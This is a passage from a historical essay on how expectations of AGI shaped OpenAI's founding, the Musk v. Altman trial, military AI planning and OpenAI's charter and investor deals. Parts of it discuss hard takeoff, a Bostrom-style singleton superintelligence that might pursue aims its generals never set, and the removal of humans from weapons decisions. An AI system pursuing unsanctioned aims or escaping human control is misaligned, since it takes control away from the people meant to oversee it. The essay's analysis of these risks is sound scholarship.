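| 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2050 |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2040 |

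People who think AGI is far off or meaningless rarely go to a conference about it. Attendees of the AGI conferences made up only 20% of the people asked but gave 42% of the answers, and their median is the same as the whole sample's. People probably selected themselves within each group too, because someone who finds the question silly is less likely to answer it. Seventy-one of the most-cited authors did not reply.

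The bias may not matter much for the predicted date of human-level AI, since the groups' medians are only ten years apart. It matters more for the intelligence explosion. Müller and Bostrom also asked how likely superintelligence was to follow within 30 years of human-level AI. The median answer was 75% overall but 50% among the most-cited authors. For a transition within two years, the medians were 10% and 5%, so few respondents in either case expected the rapid takeoff on which Bostrom's most alarming scenarios depend.

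In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked a different group, 193 fellows of the main American AI society, when they thought researchers would achieve superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. Of the 80 who replied, about two thirds chose "more than 25 years" and a quarter "never". Etzioni presented this as a refutation, but "more than 25 years" is compatible with Bostrom's figures, because a person who expected human-level machines in 2040 and superintelligence some years later would have chosen it.

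Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014, adding that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In January 2015 he gave $10 million for research on AI safety. Bill Gates also publicly praised the book. Sam Altman, then president of Y Combinator, a firm that invests in very early-stage start-ups, gave the endorsement that had the largest consequences.

### The founding of OpenAI

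Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the subject. In a second post, in March, he asked governments to regulate the technology and suggested, among other rules, that a person should have to approve each round of a program's self-improvement. He thanked several people for reading his drafts, including Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director of Yudkowsky's institute, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

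These posts show that Altman had come across the argument and was willing to repeat it. In a private email to Musk on 25 May, he wrote that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that the answer was almost definitely no. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Altman justified entering the race with the same reasoning Vinge had used in 1993 to predict that bans would fail, though nothing in the emails indicates that he took it from Vinge.

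By June Altman had a plan, which Field describes from the court exhibits in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. The laboratory's mission would be to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which seemed to him the safest version of the future. Five people would decide how to use the technology in doubtful cases: Altman, Musk, Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied that he agreed on everything. In October Altman proposed a safety board whose members would hold a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In November he wanted to put a similar rule into the bylaws and refer to it in the researchers' employment contracts.

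That month Musk explained why he would give the project time that he needed for SpaceX and his car company, Tesla. If he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term threat to human existence, he wrote, "then action should follow belief". Yudkowsky had made the same demand of singularitarians in 2000. Musk's remark is among the best available evidence of his motives, because he made it privately, before the decision and years before any lawsuit. He also suggested calling the laboratory "Freemind", in contrast to what he saw as DeepMind's plan for one ring to rule them all.

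Hassabis, Musk and Altman had similar expectations about AI but drew opposite conclusions from them. Hassabis wanted one careful team because he thought competitors would cut corners. Altman and Musk thought one team would have too much power, particularly if it was inside Google, so they founded OpenAI as a competitor.

OpenAI's public announcement, on 11 December 2015, was calmer and did not mention extinction. It described a nonprofit research company that would advance "digital intelligence" for the benefit of humanity without needing to make money. The founders wrote that human-level AI could do great good or great damage, and that it was hard to predict when it would arrive. Musk had told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talented researchers, many of whom disliked talk of doom. He had also insisted on announcing $1 billion in commitments, because a much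 smaller figure would sound hopeless beside the budgets of Google and Facebook. Thiel and Hoffman were among the donors. Hagey includes Thiel's conversations with Altman about DeepMind's progress among the influences on OpenAI.

Three weeks later, the founders discussed how the possibility of an intelligence explosion should affect OpenAI's openness. A correspondent had warned Musk that publishing AI research openly might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, explained that the concern was a "hard takeoff", the singularitarian term for an intelligence explosion too fast for anyone to respond to. In that case, an unscrupulous group with enough computers could use OpenAI's published work to build an unsafe system first. Sutskever proposed becoming less open as the technology got closer. He thought sharing everything was still right for the time being, partly because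 it helped with recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup".

### The trial as a source

Most of these emails became public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. He had left its board in 2018 after a dispute over control, and he accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying its nonprofit purpose. Both sides chose what to publish with the case in mind. OpenAI (2024) released an exchange from November 2015 in which Musk called the proposed nonprofit structure less than optimal and suggested an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit alongside it. At the trial, in Oakland in the spring of 2026, he testified that he had specifically chosen not to start a for-profit. Elsewhere in the November 2015 emails he proposed an independent nonprofit, so he seems to have changed his mind within the month.

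Musk told the jury that OpenAI exists because Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital forms of life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (Dawn, 2026) gives a longer version of the testimony, in which Musk said he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had answered that this would be fine as long as the AI survived. Musk testified eleven years after the events, which makes his account weaker evidence than the emails, and the jury heard only his side of the conversation.

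*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) places the argument at Musk's 44th birthday party in the Napa Valley in July 2015. A remark made then cannot have started the project, because Altman had proposed the laboratory in May and Musk had agreed to the plan in June. The insult may have strengthened Musk's resolve, or Musk and Page may have had the same argument earlier.

Altman testified that OpenAI was founded partly because no single person should control AGI, however good their intentions. His emails about distributed power and a board of five are consistent with that, though he gave this testimony while accusing Musk of wanting control. ABC News reported that both men said they had wanted to develop AGI safely for humanity's benefit. This shared account of the original aim is more credible because they disagreed about nearly everything else.

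The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, limited what an expert witness could say about the risk of extinction and remarked on the irony that Musk was building a company in the same field. On 18 May the nine-member advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains that the case ended before the jurors could consider its merits, so the court made no finding about what the founders had promised or believed.

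### Were these ordinary ventures?

The main alternative explanation starts in October 2012, when a deep neural network by Hinton, Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky won ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs identify the objects in photographs. Each program had five guesses per image, and theirs missed the correct label on about 15% of the images, against 26% for the runner-up. Technology companies could immediately see uses in search, speech and advertising. Facebook opened its own AI laboratory in 2013 under Yann LeCun, who has always scorned singularitarian fears, and the Chinese search company Baidu hired Andrew Ng, another sceptic, in 2014. On this view, DeepMind and OpenAI were two more entrants in a field that had become promising, and their founders' talk about AGI helped them to stand out.

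Google and Facebook would probably not have competed for DeepMind in 2014 without the previous two years' advances in deep learning, and OpenAI's recruitment plan depended on an existing pool of experts in the field. Musk also had personal reasons to oppose Google, because he had wanted to buy DeepMind himself and remained bitter about losing it.

But DeepMind's timing does not fit that explanation, because its founders set out to build general intelligence in 2010, two years before the ImageNet result, with no product and in a field that most investors avoided. They found their first major investor through the Singularity Summit, which existed because a few people believed in the singularity. The Summit was probably decisive, though Hassabis was a determined fundraiser and might have found money elsewhere. Legg had been writing about superintelligence before 2010, and his decision to pursue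 AGI at all is a clearer case of belief changing what someone did.

OpenAI's nonprofit form is more informative than its timing, because the field was already fashionable when it was founded. A normal start-up in 2015 would have sold shares, but OpenAI's founders gave up the usual claim to profits and planned a safety board before they had anything to release. Some of the researchers also gave up money. OpenAI first offered them salaries of $175,000, while Facebook had verbally offered Wojciech Zaremba, one of the founding team, about $1.25 million a year. The sacrifice was limited, though, because OpenAI raised the salaries by $100,000 the day after the launch, gave the founding team stock in Y Combinator, and paid Sutskever about $1.9 million in 2016. A nonprofit mission was also a good way to recruit idealistic scientists whom Google could outbid. But recruitment does not explain Altman's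 private message in May. He sent it before there was anyone to recruit, and he began it by asking whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI.

If DeepMind and OpenAI had not existed, Google Brain, Facebook and the universities would still have developed deep learning. A well-funded laboratory with AGI as its declared goal would probably have come later. In February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind's progress was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI should pay whatever it took to hire the best people.

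## Militaries and combat too fast for human decision, 2014 to 2023

Armed forces began to plan seriously for AI at about the time Musk and Altman were founding OpenAI. American and Chinese officers expected combat to become too fast for people to make the decisions, and at least one Chinese writer called the point at which this would happen a singularity. Unlike Good's intelligence explosion, which needs machines that can design better machines, this could happen even if machines only recognise missiles and fire at them.

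### The Third Offset

In November 2014 the US defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced a search for a new "offset", the Pentagon's word for a technical advantage that makes up for an opponent's strengths. Nuclear weapons had made up for the Soviet Union's larger armies in the 1950s, and precision-guided weapons and stealth aircraft did so from the 1970s. Hagel's deputy, Robert Work, led the effort to find a third offset. In *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (Eliason, 2017), he said that China and Russia had almost matched America's ability to link sensors, commanders and guided missiles across a whole theatre of war. They would also be fighting close to home, and had spent heavily on ways to jam, hack and blind American networks.

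The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended putting AI and autonomous systems into those networks. Work wanted learning machines, software to help commanders decide, better information for individual soldiers, mixed teams of people and robots, and weapons that coordinate with one another. He explains in *An extract from the chapter AI, Autonomy, and the Third Offset Strategy* that the planners hoped these would let them operate at a higher tempo than any adversary. They defined machine intelligence as a programmed ability to make faster decisions "as well as, or better than, humans". They expected the machines to make mistakes and accepted this as long as the decisions were no worse than people's.

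Work often said that he did not want AGI. In a 2018 speech, he said the military was looking for narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks (summarised in CNAS 2018). He described Skynet and the Terminator, the machines that turn on humanity in the *Terminator* films, as "artificial general intelligence-type" weapons. He had told an Air Force audience much the same in 2016, according to *Human-Machine Networks Will Improve Commander Decisions* (2016). Although an official has good reason to reassure the public about killer robots, the projects were consistent with what he said. Project Maven, which Work founded in 2017, used image recognition to search drone video that analysts would otherwise have had to watch.

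Work expected a larger change later, which he called robotic warfare. He gave three reasons: an active-duty service member cost well over $100,000 a year, guided weapons would make future battles extremely deadly, and machines would become able to do more of the dangerous work. All three would hold even if AI never matched a general's judgement.

### Why speed is enough

Officers often describe combat using Air Force colonel John Boyd's loop, in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. A simpler version has three stages, which are sensing, deciding and striking. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a crew needs 60 seconds to find a target, 30 to decide whether to fire and 120 to aim and hit it. Better sensors and weapons then cut the search to 2 seconds and the strike to 10, but an officer still takes 30 seconds to approve each shot. Whatever the exact figures, the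 decision takes up a larger share of the total time when sensing and striking get faster and deciding does not.

| | Sensing | Deciding | Striking | Total | Share spent deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 60 s | 30 s | 120 s | 210 s | 14% |
| Machines sense and strike, an officer decides | 2 s | 30 s | 10 s | 42 s | 71% |
| Machines do everything | 2 s | 1 s | 10 s | 13 s | 8% |

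The officer is no slower than before, but the officer's decision now takes up most of the loop. Handing that decision to a machine would have saved 14% of the time under the old system and saves 69% under the new one. A fully automated opponent can strike twice before the officer approves a single shot. Every improvement in sensors or missiles therefore adds to the pressure to replace the officer with a machine, which only has to judge about as well.

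The argument that combat is too fast for human decision is strongest where seconds decide the outcome, as when a ship defends itself against incoming missiles, and navies automated much of that task long ago. It is weak where a fleet needs a week to arrive, because half a minute of thought then makes no practical difference. Mistakes also matter more when the target might be a civilian bus, or when a strike might start a war. An officer can sometimes avoid the delay by approving a type of target in advance, for a limited area and time. An attack also cannot take less time than the weapon's flight, so combat can speed up only to that limit, whereas in an intelligence explosion each gain would speed up the next.

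A 2012 Pentagon directive, revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons. Most need a special review by senior officials, but the directive exempts some supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks.

Officials disagreed about how long people could stay involved elsewhere. Hurst (2016), in *Should US Unleash War Robots?*, reposted a report that Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, feared the United States would handicap itself by insisting on human control if its opponents let their robots fire freely. Kendall also worried that Work was too optimistic in expecting people and machines together to beat machines alone. Army leaders answered that unsupervised robots would shoot civilians. Kendall's fear resembles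 Vinge's prediction that rivals would prefer unrestricted machines, but a weapons buyer could easily have it without reading Vinge.

### Hyperwar

John Allen, a retired Marine general who had commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, and Amir Husain, the chief executive of the AI company SparkCognition, took the argument furthest in "On Hyperwar", published in the US Naval Institute's magazine in July 2017. C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017) describes the article's scenes of autonomous weapons fighting in swarms on land, at sea, in the air, in space and on computer networks. *When machines will do the planning, executing, and adapting to the reality*, an extract from Husain and Allen's later book, defines hyperwar as conflict in which human decisions are almost entirely absent from Boyd's loop. People would give broad instructions, and machines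 would make thousands of individual decisions without further human input.

Husain and Allen added that machines do not tire and that software is cheap to copy, so an army could have an almost unlimited supply of "tactical, operational, and strategic decision-making". The argument from speed does not support the word "strategic". Copying a program that picks targets well does not enable it to plan a campaign or decide whether a war is worth fighting. A machine would need to be much closer to AGI to do that, and Husain and Allen do not explain where such a machine would come from. Husain also had a commercial interest in the forecast, since his company sold AI.

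The word "hyperwar" caught on among professional writers on war. A Defense Department programme invited both men to speak in December 2021, and according to a summary of the session by NSI (2021), they expected the time needed to complete the loop to fall to nearly zero. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, an article in a Marine Corps University journal, uses "hyperwar" as a common name for future combat and treats the shortening of the loop as inevitable. *On War and Hyperwar*, from the University of Denver's Korbel School, criticises the discussion of future war for drawing too much on science fiction.

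### A singularity on the battlefield

The phrase "battlefield singularity" became known in the West through Elsa Kania, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, the Washington think tank that Work had led until he became Hagel's deputy in 2014. In *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania (2017) examined publicly available Chinese-language sources, namely official plans, press reports, articles by officers and academics, technical papers and patents. She used "AI" to mean narrow AI. She found that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) expected a shift from "informatized" warfare, which depends on computer networks, to "intelligentized" warfare, which would depend just as heavily on AI.

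In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The match greatly impressed Chinese officers, and the PLA's leading institutions held workshops on what it meant for command. Some officers compared the board to a battlefield and the player to a general, but the comparison is loose, because Go players can see the whole board and both sides follow the rules. The match may have been DeepMind's largest influence on military thought in these years, although its founders had tried to keep their technology out of weapons.

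Kania reported that "certain PLA thinkers" expected a singularity at which the human mind could no longer keep up with combat. Intelligent machines would do most of the fighting, while people planned, supervised and kept the final authority without taking part in each decision. Her notes for this passage all cite one article, by Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College, published three days after the AlphaGo match ended. Chinese uses one word, *qidian*, for the mathematical, the technological and the battlefield singularity, so Chen may well have taken the term from readers of Kurzweil. But the idea Kania describes concerned the pace of operations and did not include machines that improve themselves.

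Kania's study contained qualifications that readers who knew only its title could easily have missed. She did not present one instructor's article as doctrine. She wrote that the PLA appeared to have no formal strategy for AI and that its officers were unlikely to agree on removing people from the loop. She also saw that Chinese military culture could either encourage or discourage handing decisions to machines. Senior commanders distrusted their subordinates, which might make machines attractive, but they also disliked giving up control, which might make them refuse to delegate to machines as well. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who ran the military's science and technology commission and far outranked Chen, expected the highest form of intelligence to combine people and machines.

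Chinese officers described the future in terms similar to those of the American military partly because they were reading American work. Kania found that they followed the Third Offset closely and had written several articles about Deep Green, an American research programme of the 2000s that tried to predict the results of a commander's options. They had also begun to use the American distinction between a person "in the loop", who approves each action, and one "on the loop", who supervises and can step in.

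### What 52 Chinese articles said

Four years later, *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021), a study for the research organisation CNA, provided a larger sample for checking how common Chen's view was. It analysed 52 articles that Chinese outlets published between October 2017 and December 2020. The sample starts on the day Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that the PLA would speed up "military intelligentization". The official newspaper *PLA Daily* published 69% of the articles, and writers from the PLA's main research academy contributed more than a quarter.

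Human-machine teaming appeared in 34 of the 52, and most writers expected people to stay in command, especially of strategy. Some of their reasons were practical, such as human commanders' ability to improvise and find weaknesses in an enemy's machines. Others came from Marxist and Maoist teaching, which holds that people are the decisive factor in war. One writer warned that complete autonomy for machines would be a disaster for humanity. A minority agreed with Chen that combat would become too fast for humans, but went further and expected machines to eventually replace people completely.

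The two camps overlapped. Most of the articles that Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite for the minority view also appear in their notes as support for human control. The writers seem to have thought that machines would take over the fast decisions in a battle while people kept the slow ones, as the argument from speed implies. The singularity is not among the main themes that Pollpeter and Kerrigan identify.

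Their sample has its own bias, because they searched for articles on "intelligent warfare" and "military intelligentization" and so mostly found authors who already took the subject seriously. Party newspapers also have reason to repeat that people matter more than weapons. The articles are commentary for a wide readership, and officers may argue differently in classified planning. The study still supports Kania's caution more than it supports her title. Pollpeter and Kerrigan concluded that the PLA had not reached an official understanding of intelligent warfare and would probably need one before it could write a doctrine.

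### Kurzweil and Bostrom in military journals

A few American military writers used singularitarian arguments directly. Sam White, deputy director of the Army War College's Center for Strategic Leadership, wrote an essay for War Room, the college's online journal, in 2018 or later. He started from Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and repeated the forecast that by 2045 a $1,000 processor would be a billion times more intelligent than all people combined. He also quoted Vinge's argument that bans would fail. White concluded that an arms race was under way "like it or not" and that the Army should put its effort into AI instead of better howitzers and tanks.

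White's use of Kurzweil provides weak evidence for his argument. He writes that technology advanced a million times between 2000 and 2007, but Kurzweil thought computing power was doubling every year by then, which amounts to only a 128-fold increase in seven years. White also cites the prediction that $1,000 would buy 10 quadrillion calculations per second by 2020. A $700 graphics card from that year could do about 30 trillion standard calculations per second, roughly 300 times fewer. His more practical evidence is unrelated to a singularity. By the Army's own method of comparing forces, an American rocket-artillery battalion had a 31% advantage over its Soviet-designed counterpart at the turn of the century, but a 40% disadvantage against a newer Russian model in 2016.

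White's essay shows that more than a decade after Kurzweil's 2004 keynote, a senior member of the Army's college still found his forecasts persuasive. In the essay, the expectation of a singularity is a stated reason for a recommendation rather than a decision, and White was writing in a personal capacity.

In *The Singleton Paradox*, published in the Marine Corps University's *Journal of Advanced Military Studies*, Zweibelson (2023) asked what would happen to war if a superintelligent machine became Bostrom's singleton and made the world's major decisions alone. Such a machine might end war by settling every dispute, or nations might fight to stop one another from building it. Zweibelson mainly argued that military theory assumes a human mind on each side. A superintelligence might fight in ways its own generals could not understand, or pursue aims they had never set, and the idea of a person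 in or on the loop would then be meaningless.

This argument is singularitarian, and speed plays only a small part in it. Zweibelson thought such machines were probably decades or even centuries away, and he complained that the military had no serious debate about them. Audiences of officers laughed at killer robots and moved on to more immediate matters. His complaint suggests that no Pentagon programme or doctrine dealt with the subject, because he wanted to draw attention to it and would have had good reason to mention one.

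### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, with Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt as chairman and Work as vice-chairman. In their final report of March 2021, the commissioners were cautious about AGI. They wrote that progress towards more general abilities could bring sudden leaps in what AI can do and new risks. They recommended that the government watch for such advances and fund research to keep AI systems safe and in line with human goals.

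That went further than Work had at the Pentagon, but the commissioners treated AGI as a contingency and did not base their plans on it. They justified their main recommendations by citing competition with China, which they warned could overtake the United States as the leader in AI within a decade. They also opposed a treaty to ban autonomous weapons and wanted humans to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons.

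The argument that combat was becoming too fast for human decision was a stated reason for the Third Offset and probably changed what the Pentagon bought, but Work and his planners did not need to get it from singularitarians. Chen's article borrowed singularitarian vocabulary, and only individual writers cited singularitarian ideas as reasons for their recommendations. No known weapon, budget or doctrine of these years depended on the expectation of superintelligence. Chinese military writers and the Pentagon began to treat AGI as a planning matter only in 2025 and 2026, after companies had spent several years and many billions of dollars trying to build it.

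## Company charters and investments built on the expectation of AGI, 2016 to 2023

Beliefs about AGI are easiest to test when people must give up money or control to act on them. Between 2016 and 2023, OpenAI's leaders wrote the expectation of AGI into a charter, a limit on investors' profits and a licence for Microsoft. Several of their colleagues left to found Anthropic and later gave a trust the power to choose some of the company's directors. Masayoshi Son, the head of the Tokyo investment company SoftBank, raised nearly $100 billion while predicting a singularity. The belief clearly affected how the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic set up their companies. But OpenAI has since given up two of its three provisions and left the third out of a newer statement of principles. Son sold a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia that would have covered the losses from most of his mistakes.

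### Who should control AGI

By 2017 OpenAI's founders doubted that a nonprofit could raise enough money. Their programs for the video game Dota 2 kept improving with more computing power, and in June Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI needed ten times as many graphics processors, the chips used to train neural networks, within two months. In July Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and suggested it was another reason to change course. Brockman replied with a plan in three stages: a nonprofit until the end of the year, a for-profit company from 2018, and eventually a government project, for which he wrote "when: ??" instead of a date.

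In the talks that followed, Musk asked for a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the role of chief executive, according to emails that OpenAI released during the lawsuit. He expected his influence to fall to 25% as the board grew to about 16 people, which he thought was the right size "if this board really ends up deciding the fate of the world".

Sutskever and Brockman explained their refusal in an email to Musk on 20 September. They wrote that he might keep absolute control over AGI, whatever he intended at the time, and that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". In the same email, they asked Altman why he wanted the title of chief executive so much and whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. Musk broke off the talks within ten minutes.

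The expectation of AGI seems to have changed this decision, since an ordinary start-up would probably have accepted a very rich backer's demand for control. Sutskever and Brockman also had a financial motive, and admitted in the email that the prospect of a return in two or three years had been driving their decisions. TechCentral.ie's *Nadella to testify on role in OpenAI's founding* (2026) reports that Brockman seemed keen on "making money for us" in a 2017 diary entry.

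### The promise to help a rival

In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter that defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

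OpenAI promised to stop competing with a rival, and to help it, if the rival shared OpenAI's values and was close to building AGI first. A company would have no reason to make this promise unless it expected AGI. If racing makes developers careless, as Bostrom had warned, the laboratory in second place can make everyone safer by dropping out. But outsiders could not easily hold OpenAI to the promise, because its own leaders would judge whether a rival shared their values and how close it was, and would work out the details case by case. The promise would not apply if they believed that OpenAI was ahead.

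OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the conditions for it to step aside. In April 2026, Altman (2026) left that promise out of *Our principles*, writing instead that OpenAI would sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. Desmarais (2026) concluded in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The Charter was still on the company's website in June, so OpenAI had not formally withdrawn the promise. By then Anthropic, which investors valued at about $800 billion, was a plausible candidate for such a rival.

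### A limit on profits

After Musk left, Altman and his colleagues looked for a way to raise billions of dollars without giving up the nonprofit's purpose. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and everything above that would go to the nonprofit. Investors and employees agreed in writing that the Charter came first, even if they lost their entire stake. Directors who held stakes could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

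A return of 100 times is extremely rare, so the cap would cost investors almost nothing unless OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history. Its leaders expected it to, and wrote that success would produce orders of magnitude more value than they would owe to investors and staff. The cap was therefore an enormous concession for an investor who expected AGI, though a small one for a sceptic.

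The cap on investors' returns was meant partly to share the wealth. In OpenAI's 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman added that a cap would remove the incentive to pursue unlimited profit at the risk of releasing something catastrophically dangerous. It does so only for investors who have reached the cap, because someone who has made 40 times the original stake but is still below the cap gains from every further dollar.

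OpenAI negotiated later profit caps with each investor, and Altman said in 2021 that they were in "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a post on LessWrong. The Economist reported in 2023 that the first investors' cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, taking it above 600 times their investment within a decade. *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a reason for the change. If the company was worth $3 billion or less in 2019 and $300 billion in 2025, its first investors would have reached 100 times their investment. The estimate ignores the shares that OpenAI issued in between, but it suggests that the cap was close to limiting those investors' returns.

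OpenAI (2025) announced in May that it would drop the cap. Altman's explanation rested partly on a belief about AGI. He said a cap had made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort", but not with many successful AGI companies. He also told reporters, as the head of any fast-growing business might, that demand was higher than expected and the company needed easier access to capital (Fortune, 2025).

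The change took effect that October. According to *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), the nonprofit kept control and received shares worth about $130 billion, and would receive more if OpenAI reached a certain valuation. Microsoft's stake, worth about $135 billion, was roughly 27%, so the nonprofit's was about 26%. The nonprofit had exchanged a claim on everything above the caps for about a quarter of the company. This is a good bargain if OpenAI earns ordinary profits, because the nonprofit might have received very little under the old terms, but a very bad one if AGI brings the riches that the founders predicted in 2019.

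### What AGI meant to Microsoft

Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 and became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that the licences existed to fund the work on AGI and that OpenAI would refuse any that went against its mission. AGI itself stayed outside the deal. The intention was that no investor should own it, but somebody then had to decide when it had arrived. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the answer through successive agreements:

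| Terms | How the parties decide that AGI exists | What AGI would change |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board decides | Microsoft has no licence to it |
| 2023 | OpenAI's systems can earn early investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion | Microsoft loses its rights |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and an independent panel of experts verifies it | Microsoft's exclusive rights and share of revenue end, but it can use later models until 2032 |
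| April 2026 | They no longer need to | Nothing in the published terms |

The 2023 definition of AGI has little to do with intelligence. It requires the ability to earn $100 billion, so a very good search engine could qualify before a machine that surpassed every scientist. The definition protected Microsoft, which would lose access to OpenAI's technology only when OpenAI could pay everything it owed. The risk to Microsoft may have been even smaller, since The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* cites a source who said Microsoft would have access to anything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI.

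Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners (Microsoft, 2025). In April 2026, OpenAI announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026), and Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect.

Microsoft's executives had more ordinary reasons for investing. In January 2018 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote that he could not tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it would help Microsoft get ahead, although he had heard that Musk was telling everyone about imminent AGI breakthroughs. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, worried that OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon in a huff".

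By June 2019 Scott was much more interested. In an email that became a court exhibit, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), he wrote that he had dismissed the game-playing programs of OpenAI and DeepMind as stunts, but became "very, very worried" when he found that Microsoft was years behind in large-scale machine learning. Microsoft had needed about six months to train its own copy of BERT, a Google language model that was already improving Google's search results and Gmail. Nadella replied that the email explained "why I want us to do this". The exhibit has long redactions, so Scott may have given other reasons for his interest.

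Microsoft's later planning also looks conventional. Quartz (2026) reports further investments of $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes documents showing that by early 2023 the company was aiming for a $92 billion return, about seven times the $13 billion it put in. Nadella did not need to believe in AGI to sign a contract that excluded it. If he thought AGI was remote, he would have seen no loss in the exclusion. But belief in AGI affected Microsoft indirectly, because Scott noticed that ambition at OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain was driving the design of everything from chips to data centres.

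### The bet on scale

OpenAI needed Microsoft's money because its researchers expected larger models to keep getting better. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, put numbers on this in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its "loss" measures how badly it does so. Kaplan and McCandlish's team found that loss fell smoothly as they increased the size of the model, the amount of text and the computing power. For computing power, C, the relationship was approximately

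loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Increasing computing power tenfold lowers a language model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, by about 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing power. Some of the trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range, so a laboratory could train small models cheaply and estimate how well a much larger one would predict text.

Under a scaling law, each equal improvement takes ten times as much computing power as the last, and progress does not feed on itself as it does in Kurzweil's accelerating returns. The formula also doesn't predict which new abilities will appear at a given loss, or whether any loss amounts to general intelligence. In 2022 a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they used, though the general trend still held. The team's model Chinchilla,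 with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), outperformed a model four times as large that had used the same computing power.

OpenAI's leaders were betting on scale well before they had these measurements. In July 2017 Sutskever asked for 5,000 GPUs instead of 600, at a cost of about $12 million plus $5 million to $6 million in running costs over the next year. He expected that within three years robotics would be "completely solved" and AIs would consistently win programming contests, but neither happened in that time. He also thought AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion in hardware. He was right that computing power would matter, but his hardware estimate was far too low. By 2025 Altman was writing of "hundreds of billions of dollars" for computing.

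OpenAI staked more on a single approach than Google did in these years, though it did not outspend Google overall. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain already had around 100,000 GPUs, and Google researchers had invented the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as its predecessor. A research department that needed useful products would have had trouble justifying such a jump before anyone knew what the model could do. Belief in AGI probably brought this investment forward by a year or more. After GPT-3, and especially after ChatGPT in November 2022, other companies could see the results and had a commercial reason to follow.

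The same belief helped to raise money. Brockman wrote in January 2018 that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years, and that they had found some appetite for donations but a "very large appetite for investments". Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that such promises attract money because they are vague. Nobody can check a promise about an undefined technology in the distant future, so investors stay excited for longer than they would about an ordinary product. The $100 billion definition fits this argument, since the parties to the contract needed a firmer definition than the Charter's once money depended on it. Brockman's ten-year limit fits less well, because people can check it in 2028. Microsoft, the largest investor, was also not relying on the promise.

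Former OpenAI staff have disagreed about whether its mission required so much money. Rosie Campbell, who had worked there on safety policy, testified in 2026 that the company needed computing power for commercial products but "not necessarily" to achieve its mission, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Sutskever, who had also left, told the same court that "if there's no funding, there is no big computer."

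### Anthropic and its trust

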